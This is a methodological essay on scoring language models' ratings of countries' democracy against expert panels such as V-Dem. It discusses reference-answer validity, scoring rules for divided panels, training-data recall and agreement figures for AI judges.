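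In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng point out that none of the replies disputes their finding about electoral competition or directly tests for a bias that changes over time. They also ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer. Voters may be punishing them for it, but nobody has shown this.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel and colleagues, 2024) used observable indicators to estimate democracy scores and found no change or "at most" a modest decline. John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein helped write both that paper and V-Dem's reply. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela.

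### V-Dem's experiment on its own experts

V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues later tested the gloom hypothesis more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). They added a short, voluntary survey to V-Dem's 2024 round of ratings, and 334 experts completed it, about 20% of those eligible. They registered their main analyses in advance and took comments on the design from Little and Meng.

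About 88% of the experts thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. Their view of the world could have influenced their view of their country, or the reverse, since someone who sees democracy decline at home may assume that the same is happening elsewhere.

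To separate these possibilities, the researchers randomly chose about half of the experts to answer the question about the world first. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own country, this group should be more negative about their country than the others. As a comparison, the researchers also asked whether the country's restaurants had improved. The answers run from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

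| | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the expert's country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in the expert's country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about the world made experts more pessimistic about restaurants but not about democracy, the subject they know. Their results don't really support that contrast. Both differences are negative, their intervals overlap heavily, and the one for democracy is compatible with either no effect or a drop of a tenth of the scale. The test is also mild, because changing the order of two questions is a small influence compared with ten years of bad news, especially for people who had already absorbed that news.

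The researchers also compared the experts' opinions with changes in their V-Dem ratings between 2012 and 2023. On the indicators behind the Liberal Democracy Index, experts' opinions about their own country predicted these changes better than their opinions about the world. In a simulation, experts as pessimistic about the world as the real ones lowered their ratings by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change. Equally optimistic experts raised theirs by 0.04. Marquardt and colleagues consider this effect minor.

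This association is minor next to the differences between countries, but the average change in these experts' real ratings was also only −0.03. If gloom caused the whole association, experts with neutral views would have recorded almost no average decline. The study gives no reason to think it did, because experts who saw things get worse at home would both lower their ratings and feel worse about the world. Still, a bias too small to matter for Hungary's ratings could greatly distort a global average that has barely changed.

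Little and Meng have shown that electoral competition did not weaken and that a small global decline in expert ratings is weak evidence of a real one. V-Dem's researchers have shown that simple indicators miss much of what people mean by democracy, and that the most obvious forms of pessimism among experts don't appear in their data. Neither group has measured how experts' standards changed over the decade. An evaluator shouldn't use "yes" as the true answer to "Did the average country become less democratic in the 2010s?", but can safely use it when the same question is asked about Hungary.

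### Does the question have an answer?

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists which of four descriptions best fits the United States. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 55% chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on those in power, 41% chose unfairly tilted elections with weak checks, and the other 4% chose one of the two more extreme descriptions.

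Condorcet's reasoning would give us far too much confidence in the majority's choice from this 55–41 split. Suppose that one of the two popular descriptions is correct and each expert independently has a 55% chance of picking it. Starting from even odds, a lead of about 80 votes would put the odds that the majority is right at several million to one.

In the same survey, 81% of the experts said that American elections are mostly or fully free of fraud and manipulation, and only 4% said that district boundaries favour neither party. Since they largely agree on both points, much of their disagreement about whether elections are "fair" may be over how much the boundaries should count. Surveying more experts would give a more precise estimate of how the profession divides on that, but wouldn't show which half is right.

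In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) draws on the dispute over democratic decline to argue that claims about democracy mix facts with values, so no set of simple indicators can provide a neutral foundation. She would call a measure objective if it fits with theories of democracy, with what researchers observe and with the purposes the measure serves. For example, if a measure showed democracies often going to war with each other, its makers would have to explain why it conflicts with a well-supported generalization.

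This is a sensible way to catch bad measures, but it can't distinguish a correct consensus from one that researchers merely find comfortable. If they believe that democracies don't fight each other, and so give lower democracy scores to countries that do, the measure will fit the theory whether or not the theory is true. Crasnow says her account neither vindicates V-Dem nor settles whether democracy is declining.

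The third premise is safest for narrow questions, such as whether a government closed four newspapers. Expert agreement on whether a country is a democracy can support a verdict under a stated definition, but it can't support the definition itself.

### Choosing experts and choosing sides

A critic could still object that the choice of experts determines the political slant of the reference answers. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found some support for this objection. Across 30 aspects of American democracy, experts' assessments correlated at about 0.80 with those of Democratic voters. Their correlation with Republicans' assessments was moderate at first and dropped sharply after the 2020 election.

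The experts probably lean Democratic, as American academics generally do. But a group can agree with one party because that party is right. Part of the gap after 2020 came from Republicans' belief in widespread election fraud, which courts and recounts did not support. Where evidence can settle a question, an evaluator should look at the evidence rather than at how the experts vote. The experts' partisanship is a stronger objection where the answer depends on how to weigh several goals, as in drawing district boundaries.

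India is the most prominent case. In its 2021 *Democracy Report*, the V-Dem Institute moved the country from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar dismissed such raters as "self-appointed custodians of the world". Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, who worked for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, raised more detailed objections in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (2022). They complained that a few anonymous experts decide the scores by answering questions of opinion. They also found the results implausible, since V-Dem and Freedom House scored India close to its level during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government jailed its opponents and postponed elections.

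Knutsen and colleagues give V-Dem's general answer to complaints of this kind, which is that most experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate, and that V-Dem asks them narrower questions than whether it is an autocracy. Knutsen and colleagues also cite a study of V-Dem's corruption ratings that found no sign that experts favour countries whose politics they like.

This deals well with the charge that foreigners are judging India. V-Dem found that experts tend to rate their own countries more harshly than outsiders do, which suggests that an all-Indian panel might give lower scores. It deals less well with the complaint about anonymity, because Indians cannot check whether the panel includes anyone sympathetic to their government. Comparing experts with one another, as the corruption study did, also can't reveal a view they all share.

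The critics' argument from implausibility is also weaker than it looks. Levitsky and Way (2024), in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, consider claims of global democratic decline overstated, yet they list India among the countries where democracy did decline. Freedom House lowered India from Free to Partly Free in 2021. EIU had also lowered India's score but still called it a flawed democracy. Raters with different methods therefore agreed that democracy in India had declined, even though they classified the country differently.

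The label depends on V-Dem's cut-offs and on how much weight its index gives to the media and civil society alongside elections. In 2024, India's ruling party lost its parliamentary majority and had to form a coalition, so voters could evidently still punish a government. Someone who shares Ana's view of democracy may reasonably call India a democracy for that reason, while someone who thinks an election is unfair if the government has intimidated the press may reasonably refuse to.

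An evaluator who worries about a panel's politics can recruit a second panel with different sympathies and ask both the same narrow questions. Suppose supporters and critics of the Indian government agree that officials pressured a newspaper but disagree about whether India is an autocracy. The evaluator can treat the pressure on the newspaper as established and publish the answer about autocracy with the definitions it uses.

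### What an evaluator can claim for a consensus

An evaluator who publishes an expert consensus as a reference answer might be claiming that it is true, that it is the best available estimate, or that it is what a named group thinks, and each claim needs different evidence.

To say that a consensus is true, the evaluator needs some check on the experts from outside the panel, such as a record of the event or agreement from people who would have liked to reach a different conclusion. Little and Meng's acceptance that democracy declined in Hungary is good evidence of the second kind. Five more V-Dem experts would add much less, because they might share any bias the panel has. The question also needs a meaning that all sides accept, or a definition written into it.

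An evaluator can call a consensus the best available estimate only after comparing it with the alternatives. In Little's study, the experts' median forecast was informative, but adjusting it for pessimism made it far better. If a panel has a track record, the evaluator should correct for its known errors. Often there is no record and no better estimate. For example, no simple count captures how far Marenian editors censor themselves, so the judgement of people who know them may be the best estimate, even if it is somewhat pessimistic. The evaluator should publish that estimate with an interval and say which shared errors the interval leaves out.

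An evaluator reporting what a group thinks needs to show who was asked, how many answered, when, and how the question was worded, but not that the group is right. Bright Line Watch invites about 10,000 political scientists at American universities, and typically 5% to 10% respond. The evaluator should therefore write "55% of the 568 political scientists who responded in July 2026" rather than "55% of experts".

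| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The consensus is true | A question with an agreed meaning, and confirmation from outside the panel | "Hungary became less democratic" |
| It is the best available estimate | A comparison with other sources, correction for known errors, and an interval | "Self-censorship in Marenia is about 2 out of 4" |
| It reports what a group thinks | Who answered, how many, when, and the exact question | "55% of 568 political scientists chose this description" |

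The evidence on India supports some answers more strongly than others. "V-Dem classified India as an electoral autocracy in its 2021 report" is a true statement about what V-Dem reported. "India was less democratic in 2020 than in 2013" is at least the best available estimate, since raters with different methods and some sceptics of global decline agree on the direction. "India is an autocracy" has no such support unless the question includes V-Dem's definition. Without that definition, an evaluator who marks a model wrong for calling India a democracy is applying a standard that the question didn't state.

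## Scoring a model's ratings of countries

Once evaluators have a reference answer and know what it can establish, they can compare a model's ratings with it. If V-Dem's experts rate Marenia's press freedom 2 out of 4 and a model rates it 3, the model may be biased in Marenia's favor, may rate every country too high, or may lack information about the closed newspapers. The experts may also be wrong. Ratings for one country aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so researchers have asked models V-Dem's questions about nearly every country.

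### Two older models answer V-Dem's questions

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, rate countries as V-Dem's experts do. Each model answered 9,063 questions, covering 53 of the expert-coded indicators behind V-Dem's democracy indices in 171 countries for 2023. The prompts used V-Dem's own wording for each question and each point on its scale. The models received no examples or documents, so their answers depended on what they had learned in training. The exercise cost less than €150, while human experts would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

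Weidmann and colleagues consider rating countries one of the hardest kinds of coding. To rate whether opposition parties are independent of the regime, a coder has to know the evidence already and then decide what counts as independent, whereas a coder recording the date and place of a protest only has to find them in a news report.

For each country, the correlation between the model's scores and V-Dem's was calculated across all the indicators, and it averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1. These averages measure how well a model identifies one country's strengths and weaknesses, for example that Marenia has fairer elections than its press freedom would suggest. They don't measure how well it ranks countries, which is probably easier because countries like Denmark and North Korea are so far apart.

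The models also differed from the experts in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts did on average, and gave lower scores to about 80% of countries. Llama-3.1 scored them 0.5 points higher on average, and gave higher scores to 97%.

Both models' ratings were close to the experts' for countries on which the experts agreed, and the gaps grew as the experts disagreed more. In an earlier version of the paper, Weidmann and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the experts' scores averaged about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark but about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. The experts tended to disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries.

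Random errors in V-Dem's scores can't explain these gaps, because they would make a model's ratings look too high about as often as too low. The scale's upper limit may explain part of Llama-3.1's pattern, since a model that overrates countries can't rate any of them above the maximum. But GPT-4o mostly didn't score the best-rated countries lower, even though the scale left plenty of room to do so.

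Weidmann and colleagues describe the models as having pessimistic and optimistic "attitudes". Some of this could reflect how the models use the rating scale, since Llama-3.1 may apply words such as "mostly" and "somewhat" more generously than the experts do. V-Dem corrects its experts' ratings for such differences, but nobody corrected the models' ratings. An evaluator could test this explanation by having the models rate V-Dem's invented cases.

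Averaging the two models' scores reduced the average gap to about 0.1 points. The separate gaps of −0.28 and 0.50 average 0.11 regardless of how much the models know, so this reduction alone doesn't show that the combined scores are better informed. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) rescored the published answers in *JEV versus LLMs* and found that the averaged scores had a correlation of 0.64 with V-Dem's, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o alone, so averaging cancelled the leanings but added little knowledge. Weidmann and colleagues also point out that choosing models whose leanings cancel requires first comparing them with human experts.

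### Why "difference" and not "error"

Weidmann and colleagues call the gap between a model's rating and the experts' a "difference" because the true value is unknown. Their study responds to the dispute over whether V-Dem's experts have become too pessimistic. If the experts now rate countries half a point too low, a model that rates them half a point higher is right. Calling the gap an error assumes that the experts' ratings are correct.

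They don't always keep to this, and also write that one model "underestimated" democracy and the other "overestimated" it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by naming both the model and the experts, as in "GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's experts". "Error" is the right word only when the model was asked what V-Dem published.

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lean when it compared six older models' ratings of 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index. DeepSeek rated 71% of countries lower than the index did, and the other five models rated 87% to 97% of them lower. The average gaps ranged from about 6 to 17 points out of 100.

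The gaps were larger for freer countries. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that a free press publishes more criticism of itself, which models then learn from. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that a country that scores 10 on the index can be underrated by at most 10 points.

Five of the six models rated their developer's home country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek scored most countries below the index but scored China nearly 20 points above it. An evaluator who reported only DeepSeek's average would miss this, so it helps to break the differences down by region, regime type and the developer's home country. The word "underestimation" in the title is too strong, since Loaiza and colleagues used only one index and acknowledge that another might give different results.

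### Newer models and the risk of recall

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the V-Dem task in September 2026 with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

| | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Same score as V-Dem | Same score, where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
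|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The newer models lean less than the older ones, but their correlations are at most modestly better than GPT-4o's. Denney and DiGiuseppe didn't test the most capable models of 2026, which may do better.

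All five models did worse on the 877 scores that had changed since the previous year. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model knows about recent events should report these cases separately, because a model can get most of the others right from older information. Copying V-Dem's 2022 scores would match about 90% of its 2023 scores, far more than any of the models did, but would miss every change.

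The newer models' training data may also include V-Dem's scores. Weidmann and colleagues used version 14 of V-Dem's data because it came out after the training data for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 ended. TypeSafe, OpenAI and Qwen's developer trained their newer models after version 14 was released, so Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that some of the agreement may come from models recalling published scores.

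The results suggest that the newer models had not memorized the dataset. If they had, they would have matched V-Dem on far more than half of the questions and done as well on the changed scores as on the others. They did about as well on the changed scores as GPT-4o, which could not have learned them from version 14. Partial recall is harder to rule out because every model, including GPT-4o, could have learned scores from earlier versions, most of which were still correct in 2023.

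Another way to look for recall is to compare cases that a published source covers with cases it leaves out. Denney and DiGiuseppe did this in a separate task where JEV placed European parties from left to right by name alone. Its placements correlated with scores derived from party manifestos at 0.62 for parties that the Chapel Hill Expert Survey had also rated and at 0.47 for the rest. Recall of the survey would produce this gap, but about 80% of the unrated cases came from countries the survey had not covered that year, and JEV may know less about those countries.

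The best protection is to score the model against ratings it cannot have seen, such as those published after its training data ended or a private panel's scores. The evaluator should also turn off web search so the model can't look the ratings up. Invented countries like Marenia remove the risk entirely, but they test only whether a model can judge the facts it is given, not what it knows about real countries.

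### When AI helps to make the index

A published index will also be a less independent check on models if its makers use similar models to produce it. V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores, so outsiders can't tell why an expert gave a country a 2. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), Maerz and Weidmann propose that a language model with web access gather background information, with references, for each question. The experts would then check and rank it. A pilot compares the model's provisional scores with V-Dem's human scores in version 16, to prepare for an experiment during the coding of version 17.

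The references would make V-Dem's scores easier to examine, but the scores could become a worse test of other models. Suppose Marenia's experts, working from their own knowledge, rate its press freedom 1 because of the closed newspapers. A model rates it 3, 2 points higher, because the sources it learned from omit the closures. If the experts started from an AI briefing with the same omission, they might also rate it 3. The difference would fall to 0, and the model would appear to have improved although it had not changed.

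V-Dem's credible intervals could also be too narrow, because its measurement model treats the experts as separate sources of evidence. If five experts relied on the same briefing, their agreement would narrow the interval without adding any knowledge.

Experts who check a briefing carefully may notice what it leaves out. V-Dem could test how often they do by giving the briefings to a random half of its experts. It could then measure how much the briefings change the scores, and evaluators could use the scores from the other half. Without this experiment, it would be safer to use the last version of the data that experts coded without briefings.

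*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) treats agreement with V-Dem as evidence of consensus rather than accuracy. It recommends using models for a first pass over many countries, which would leave experts more time for contested cases. This makes sense for building an index cheaply. But if experts barely look at the uncontested cases, their scores will mostly be a model's ratings, and an evaluator will learn very little from another model's agreement with them.

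### Scoring a single number

Suppose an index rates four countries 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, with an interval that extends 0.5 points either side of each score. Three models rate the same countries:

| | Scores | Correlation | Average signed difference | Average absolute difference | Inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0 of 4 |
| Model B | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 of 4 |
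| Model C | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |

Model A's constant gap doesn't affect correlation, so correlation suits a ranking but not a test with a cut-off. Correlation also depends on which countries are in the test, as shown by the much weaker agreement between EIU and V-Dem on Western countries.

The signed difference keeps the plus and minus signs, so it shows which way a model leans. Model B gets a perfect 0 because its mistakes cancel out. GPT-6 Luna's average of −0.09 in the V-Dem task also comes from larger differences that partly cancel out. It matched V-Dem's score on 52% of questions, was one point away on 39% and at least two points away on the other 9%. Its average absolute difference, which ignores the signs, was therefore at least 0.57.

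The absolute difference doesn't show whether a model has a consistent lean or confuses one country with another. Models A and B both get 1.0, although subtracting a point from each of Model A's scores would make them perfect. An evaluator should therefore report both kinds of difference. An evaluator who corrects for a lean should calculate the size of the correction from countries outside the test.

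For comparison, a model that answered 3.5 for all four countries would have a signed difference of 0 and an absolute difference of 1.0. Models A and B do no better on absolute difference, though Model A ranks the countries correctly.

Counting how often a model falls inside the credible interval takes the uncertainty of the reference into account, but it has three drawbacks:

- Wide intervals are easier to hit, so a model can be far off on Libya and pass but slightly off on Denmark and fail.
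- The cut-off is abrupt. For the American electoral score, whose interval runs from 0.69 to 0.79, an answer of 0.69 passes and 0.68 fails.
- A perfect record is suspicious. If V-Dem's 68% intervals are accurate, a model that knew every country's true value would fall inside them only about 68% of the time. One that always falls inside has probably repeated the published estimates.

A smoother alternative is to divide the difference by half the width of the interval. The American interval extends 0.05 on either side of 0.74, so a model that gives the previous year's score, 0.84, is 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2 half-widths away.

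The way a score is calculated from a model's probabilities can also affect the result. Denney and DiGiuseppe found a correlation of 0.68 for JEV when they used the score with the highest probability, and 0.75 when they used the average of all possible scores, weighted by JEV's probabilities. An evaluator who compares models should use the same method for all of them.

None of these figures shows whether a model does as well as a human expert. V-Dem publishes its experts' individual ratings, so an evaluator can leave out one expert at a time and score both that expert and the model against the remaining experts. A correlation of 0.64 for the model would look good if the typical expert got 0.60, but poor if that expert got 0.85.

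### Scoring against a divided panel

These rules break down for the panel that split between three 0s and three 4s on Marenia's elections, where an answer of 2 has no error against the mean. The evaluator can instead ask the model what share of the panel it expects to choose each score, and compare the two distributions:

Distance = sum over all scale points of (panel's cumulative share − model's cumulative share)²

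The cumulative share at a point is the share of ratings at or below it. For a model that puts everything on 2, the calculation is:

| Scale point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's cumulative share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model's cumulative share | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The distance is 1.0. An answer of 0 has a cumulative share of 1 at every point, so its first four gaps are also 0.5 in size and its distance is the same, as it is for every other single score. A model that predicts half the panel will choose 0 and half will choose 4 has a distance of 0, the best possible result.

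The next table also includes the panel in which all six experts gave a 2:

| Model's answer | Distance from the split panel | Distance from the unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Half 0, half 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20% on each score | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last answer does surprisingly well. A model that knew nothing about either panel could average 0.3 by spreading its answer evenly, while one that always answered 2 would average 0.5. An evaluator should therefore include the even spread as a baseline, and credit a model with understanding the disagreement only if it does better than that baseline.

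Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used a similar rule to score a competition to predict how people would label short texts. In one example, four people rated the sarcasm of the reply "hi" from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the correct prediction was 50% on 1 and 25% each on 2 and 3. For scales like this one, the organizers used the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the sizes of the cumulative gaps without squaring them. Any single answer is 2.0 away from the split panel on this measure, because the panel's ratings would have to move two points on average to reach it.

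For labels without an order, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the shares for each label. On the split panel, an answer of 0 would have a distance of 1.0 and an answer of 2 a distance of 2.0, because half the experts chose 0 and nobody chose 2. That result is appealing, but the Manhattan distance doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. If all six experts had given a 4, a 3 would count as just as wrong as a 0.

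Other measures have their own problems. Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, but the organizers replaced it after researchers found that it behaved counterintuitively. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to a score that any expert chose, so it cannot grade a model that gives a single score when the experts disagree.

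The evaluator also has to decide how to get a distribution from the model. The probabilities a model assigns to its own answer may not predict the panel's ratings well. In the V-Dem task, GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen score an average probability of 0.91 but matched V-Dem only 52% of the time. It is better to ask the model directly, "What share of specialists on this country would choose each score?"

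### Do models disagree where people do?

If models mostly disagree with human raters on cases where people also disagree with each other, a model's disagreement with one rater is weak evidence of a mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether this pattern holds on 14 published political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control. Thirteen models and the three researchers classified the same 100 texts for each task, using the same written instructions.

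On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61. For every model except the oldest, agreement with the humans was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

They also left out one human at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks with more agreement, the models matched the person left out on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, but on 66% when they didn't. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts where the two humans disagreed. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models moved closer to the humans. Two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

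Nakamura and colleagues conclude that unclear texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and that human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a model disagrees. The three human labellers were graduate students with no training for the tasks, so a practised team might have set a higher standard. The labels were also based on texts supplied for the tasks, whereas a model that rates Marenia from memory may lack facts that the experts know. The result is therefore more relevant to ratings based on a shared file of evidence than to V-Dem's questions.

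A model can identify contested cases but fail to predict how people will divide over them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarizes recent evidence that the spread of models' labels only partly matches the spread of people's, and that the match varies by model. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason towards answers that a computer can check were worse at predicting disagreement when people were deeply divided, and that making them reason for longer didn't help. Those models are now old, but evaluators should not assume that a model with better mathematics skills will be better at predicting disagreement on a panel.

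### When matching the spread is the wrong goal

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model that sounds certain about an ambiguous case misrepresents it. This supports matching the spread, and is a good reason to reward a model for reflecting the disagreement among experts over Marenia. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes reproducing a group's labels from finding the true label behind them, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

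Of the five experts who rated Marenia's press freedom, four gave it a 3 without knowing about the closed newspapers, and the one who knew gave it a 0. By the cumulative formula, an answer of 3 is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 away from the panel, and an answer of 0 is 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 away. A model that answers 0 because of the closures therefore gets a score 16 times worse than one that answers 3 without taking them into account. The evaluator should show the experts the evidence and collect their ratings again before scoring any model.

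Differences in how experts use the rating scale create a similar problem. A model that reproduces these differences has learned about the experts' habits without learning anything more about Marenia, so the evaluator should first correct for them if the experts have rated enough of the same cases.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether people are making mistakes about one answer or hold different views of what the answer is. It reanalyses 500 items. For each item, four people had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their choices, and two months later the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

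Items differed in difficulty, but the four people also differed consistently in how strict they were, and certain pairs regularly accepted each other's reasoning. A single right answer would have been more plausible if some items had confused everyone and the people had otherwise behaved alike. Chew and colleagues take these patterns among the people as a sign that they had different but coherent interpretations. In such cases, they recommend scoring models against the distribution of ratings or against particular groups of raters.

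They admit the pattern is not proof. Two people may accept each other's reasoning because they share a bad habit, or because both are experts and the others are novices. The study also covered only four people and one task. An evaluator with a small panel will learn more by reading the experts' reasons than by fitting this model, though asking the experts to judge one another's reasons anonymously is easy and worth copying.

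Even when panelists genuinely disagree, the exact share giving each rating depends on whom the evaluator recruited. It would be more useful to ask the model how someone who defines democracy by elections would rate Marenia, and then how someone who requires local self-government would. This would test whether the model can identify the reasons for the panel's disagreement, regardless of how many panelists take each side. In a similar task, teams in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition predicted each person's label, and some built their overall distributions from those predictions.

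The evaluator should also look at the answer each user receives. Suppose a model calls Marenia a democracy in half of its conversations and says it isn't one in the other half. Its pooled answers match an evenly split panel perfectly, but each user hears only one side. A model that explains the division in each conversation is much more helpful, even if it scores worse under a rule that extracts only its final verdict.

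Finally, a good match doesn't mean the model will help people make good decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes matching human labels from the quality of a decision. An organization deciding whether to send election observers may care much more about wrongly trusting a rigged election than about wrongly doubting an honest one. The distance formula penalizes both mistakes equally, so the evaluator would need to penalize the first more heavily.

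### Choosing the scoring rule

The form of the reference answer largely determines how to score a model against it:

| Reference answer | Scoring rule |
|---|---|
| A figure that an index published | Right or wrong, with a small allowance for rounding |
| One estimate with an interval | Signed and absolute differences, also divided by half the interval's width |
| A ranking of countries | Correlation, with a list of the countries |
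| A range of defensible scores | 0 inside the range, otherwise the distance to its nearer end |
| A distribution of experts' scores | Cumulative distance, compared with an even spread |
| Two answers with different definitions | A separate score under each definition |

Some cases in a yes-or-no test may still have no settled answer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest keeping such cases in an average by counting them all as "no", then all as "yes", and reporting both results. An evaluator can do something similar with accuracy. If a model is right about 70 of 85 clear cases and another 15 are disputed, its accuracy is between 70% and 85%. A second model that is right about 74 of the clear cases has a range of 74% to 89%. The second model leads by four on the clear cases, but the ranges overlap, so the disputed cases could reverse its lead.

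## Scoring written answers

Chatbot users rarely ask for a rating from 0 to 4. They ask whether Marenia is democratic and get several paragraphs back, so the evaluator needs a rubric instead of a number. A rubric can reward at least three qualities. The first is accuracy about who holds which view and why, for example that Tomas denies that Marenia is a democracy because the government appoints the mayors. The second is equal treatment of opposed requests, so that Ana and Tomas get equally good help when each wants an essay for their own side. The third is good argument, with reasons that support the conclusion.

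A model can score well on equal treatment and badly on accuracy. For example, it might write Ana a good essay which falsely claims that Marenians elect their mayors, and write Tomas an equally good essay which falsely claims that officials cancelled the last election.

### Accuracy about who holds which view

Forum AI is a company that tests how chatbots handle news and politics. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok before the 2026 midterm elections. AI judges then graded 12,542 responses for factual accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company builds its rubrics and judges:

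1. Staff collect the political questions that people bring to chatbots.
2. In long sessions, experts explain what a good answer looks like and how they would take a response apart. Staff turn this into criteria.
3. The experts apply the criteria to real responses. Where they reach different conclusions, staff rewrite the criteria and test agreement again.
4. Staff give the AI judges the experts' grades and the reasoning behind them, then adjust the judges until their grades match.

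Forum AI's experts include former Cabinet officials, economists and journalists, and the company wants their names to be public. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that well-known people are harder to pressure because they have reputations to protect. V-Dem hides its experts' names because being named could put them at risk. Both policies make sense, since a former American official risks much less by being named than a Marenian judge does.

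The judges found at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's responses, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Some errors were misattributions. Claude credited two quotes on Democrats' campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, but they came from Adelita Grijalva. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer, when asked about liberals' views of gun regulations. Better responses used polls by Pew and Gallup.

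This standard is useful for contested topics such as gun control. An evaluator can't look up whether gun control is justified, but can check polls for how many liberals support it and what reasons they give. The evaluator still has to decide whose views belong in the answer. If an answer about Marenia accurately reports the views of the ruling party and the army but leaves out everyone else's, it contains no errors, so the rubric should list the views that a good answer must cover.

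### What 86% agreement leaves out

Forum AI reports that its judges reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus, but the announcement does not include several other figures needed to interpret that result.

One benchmark for an automated judge is how often the experts agreed with each other. If a typical expert matches the other experts' consensus on 80% of responses, a judge that matches it on 86% is doing very well. If a typical expert matches it on 97%, the same judge is clearly worse than the people it replaces.

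The agreement rate also has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Almost a quarter of the responses failed the neutrality check. If the experts would also have failed a quarter, a judge that passed everything would agree with them 75% of the time. A judge that failed a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time, so 86% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.63. Chance agreement can be even higher where failures are rare. If 9% of ChatGPT's responses contain errors, a judge that never finds any is right 91% of the time.

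A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on whether the evaluator counts responses that split them. Suppose the experts disagree about 20 responses out of 100 and the evaluator drops those. A judge that matches the experts on 86% of the remaining 80 agrees with them on about 69. If it matches the majority on only half of the other 20, its agreement across all 100 is about 79%. Forum AI acknowledges that its judges capture the "central tendency" of expert judgement, and it refers the hardest cases to its experts and leadership. That is sensible for grading, but Forum AI should state whether its agreement figure includes those cases.

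Finally, Forum AI adjusted the judges until they reached 86%. The judges will probably do worse on new responses unless Forum AI measured that figure on responses it hadn't used for the adjustment.

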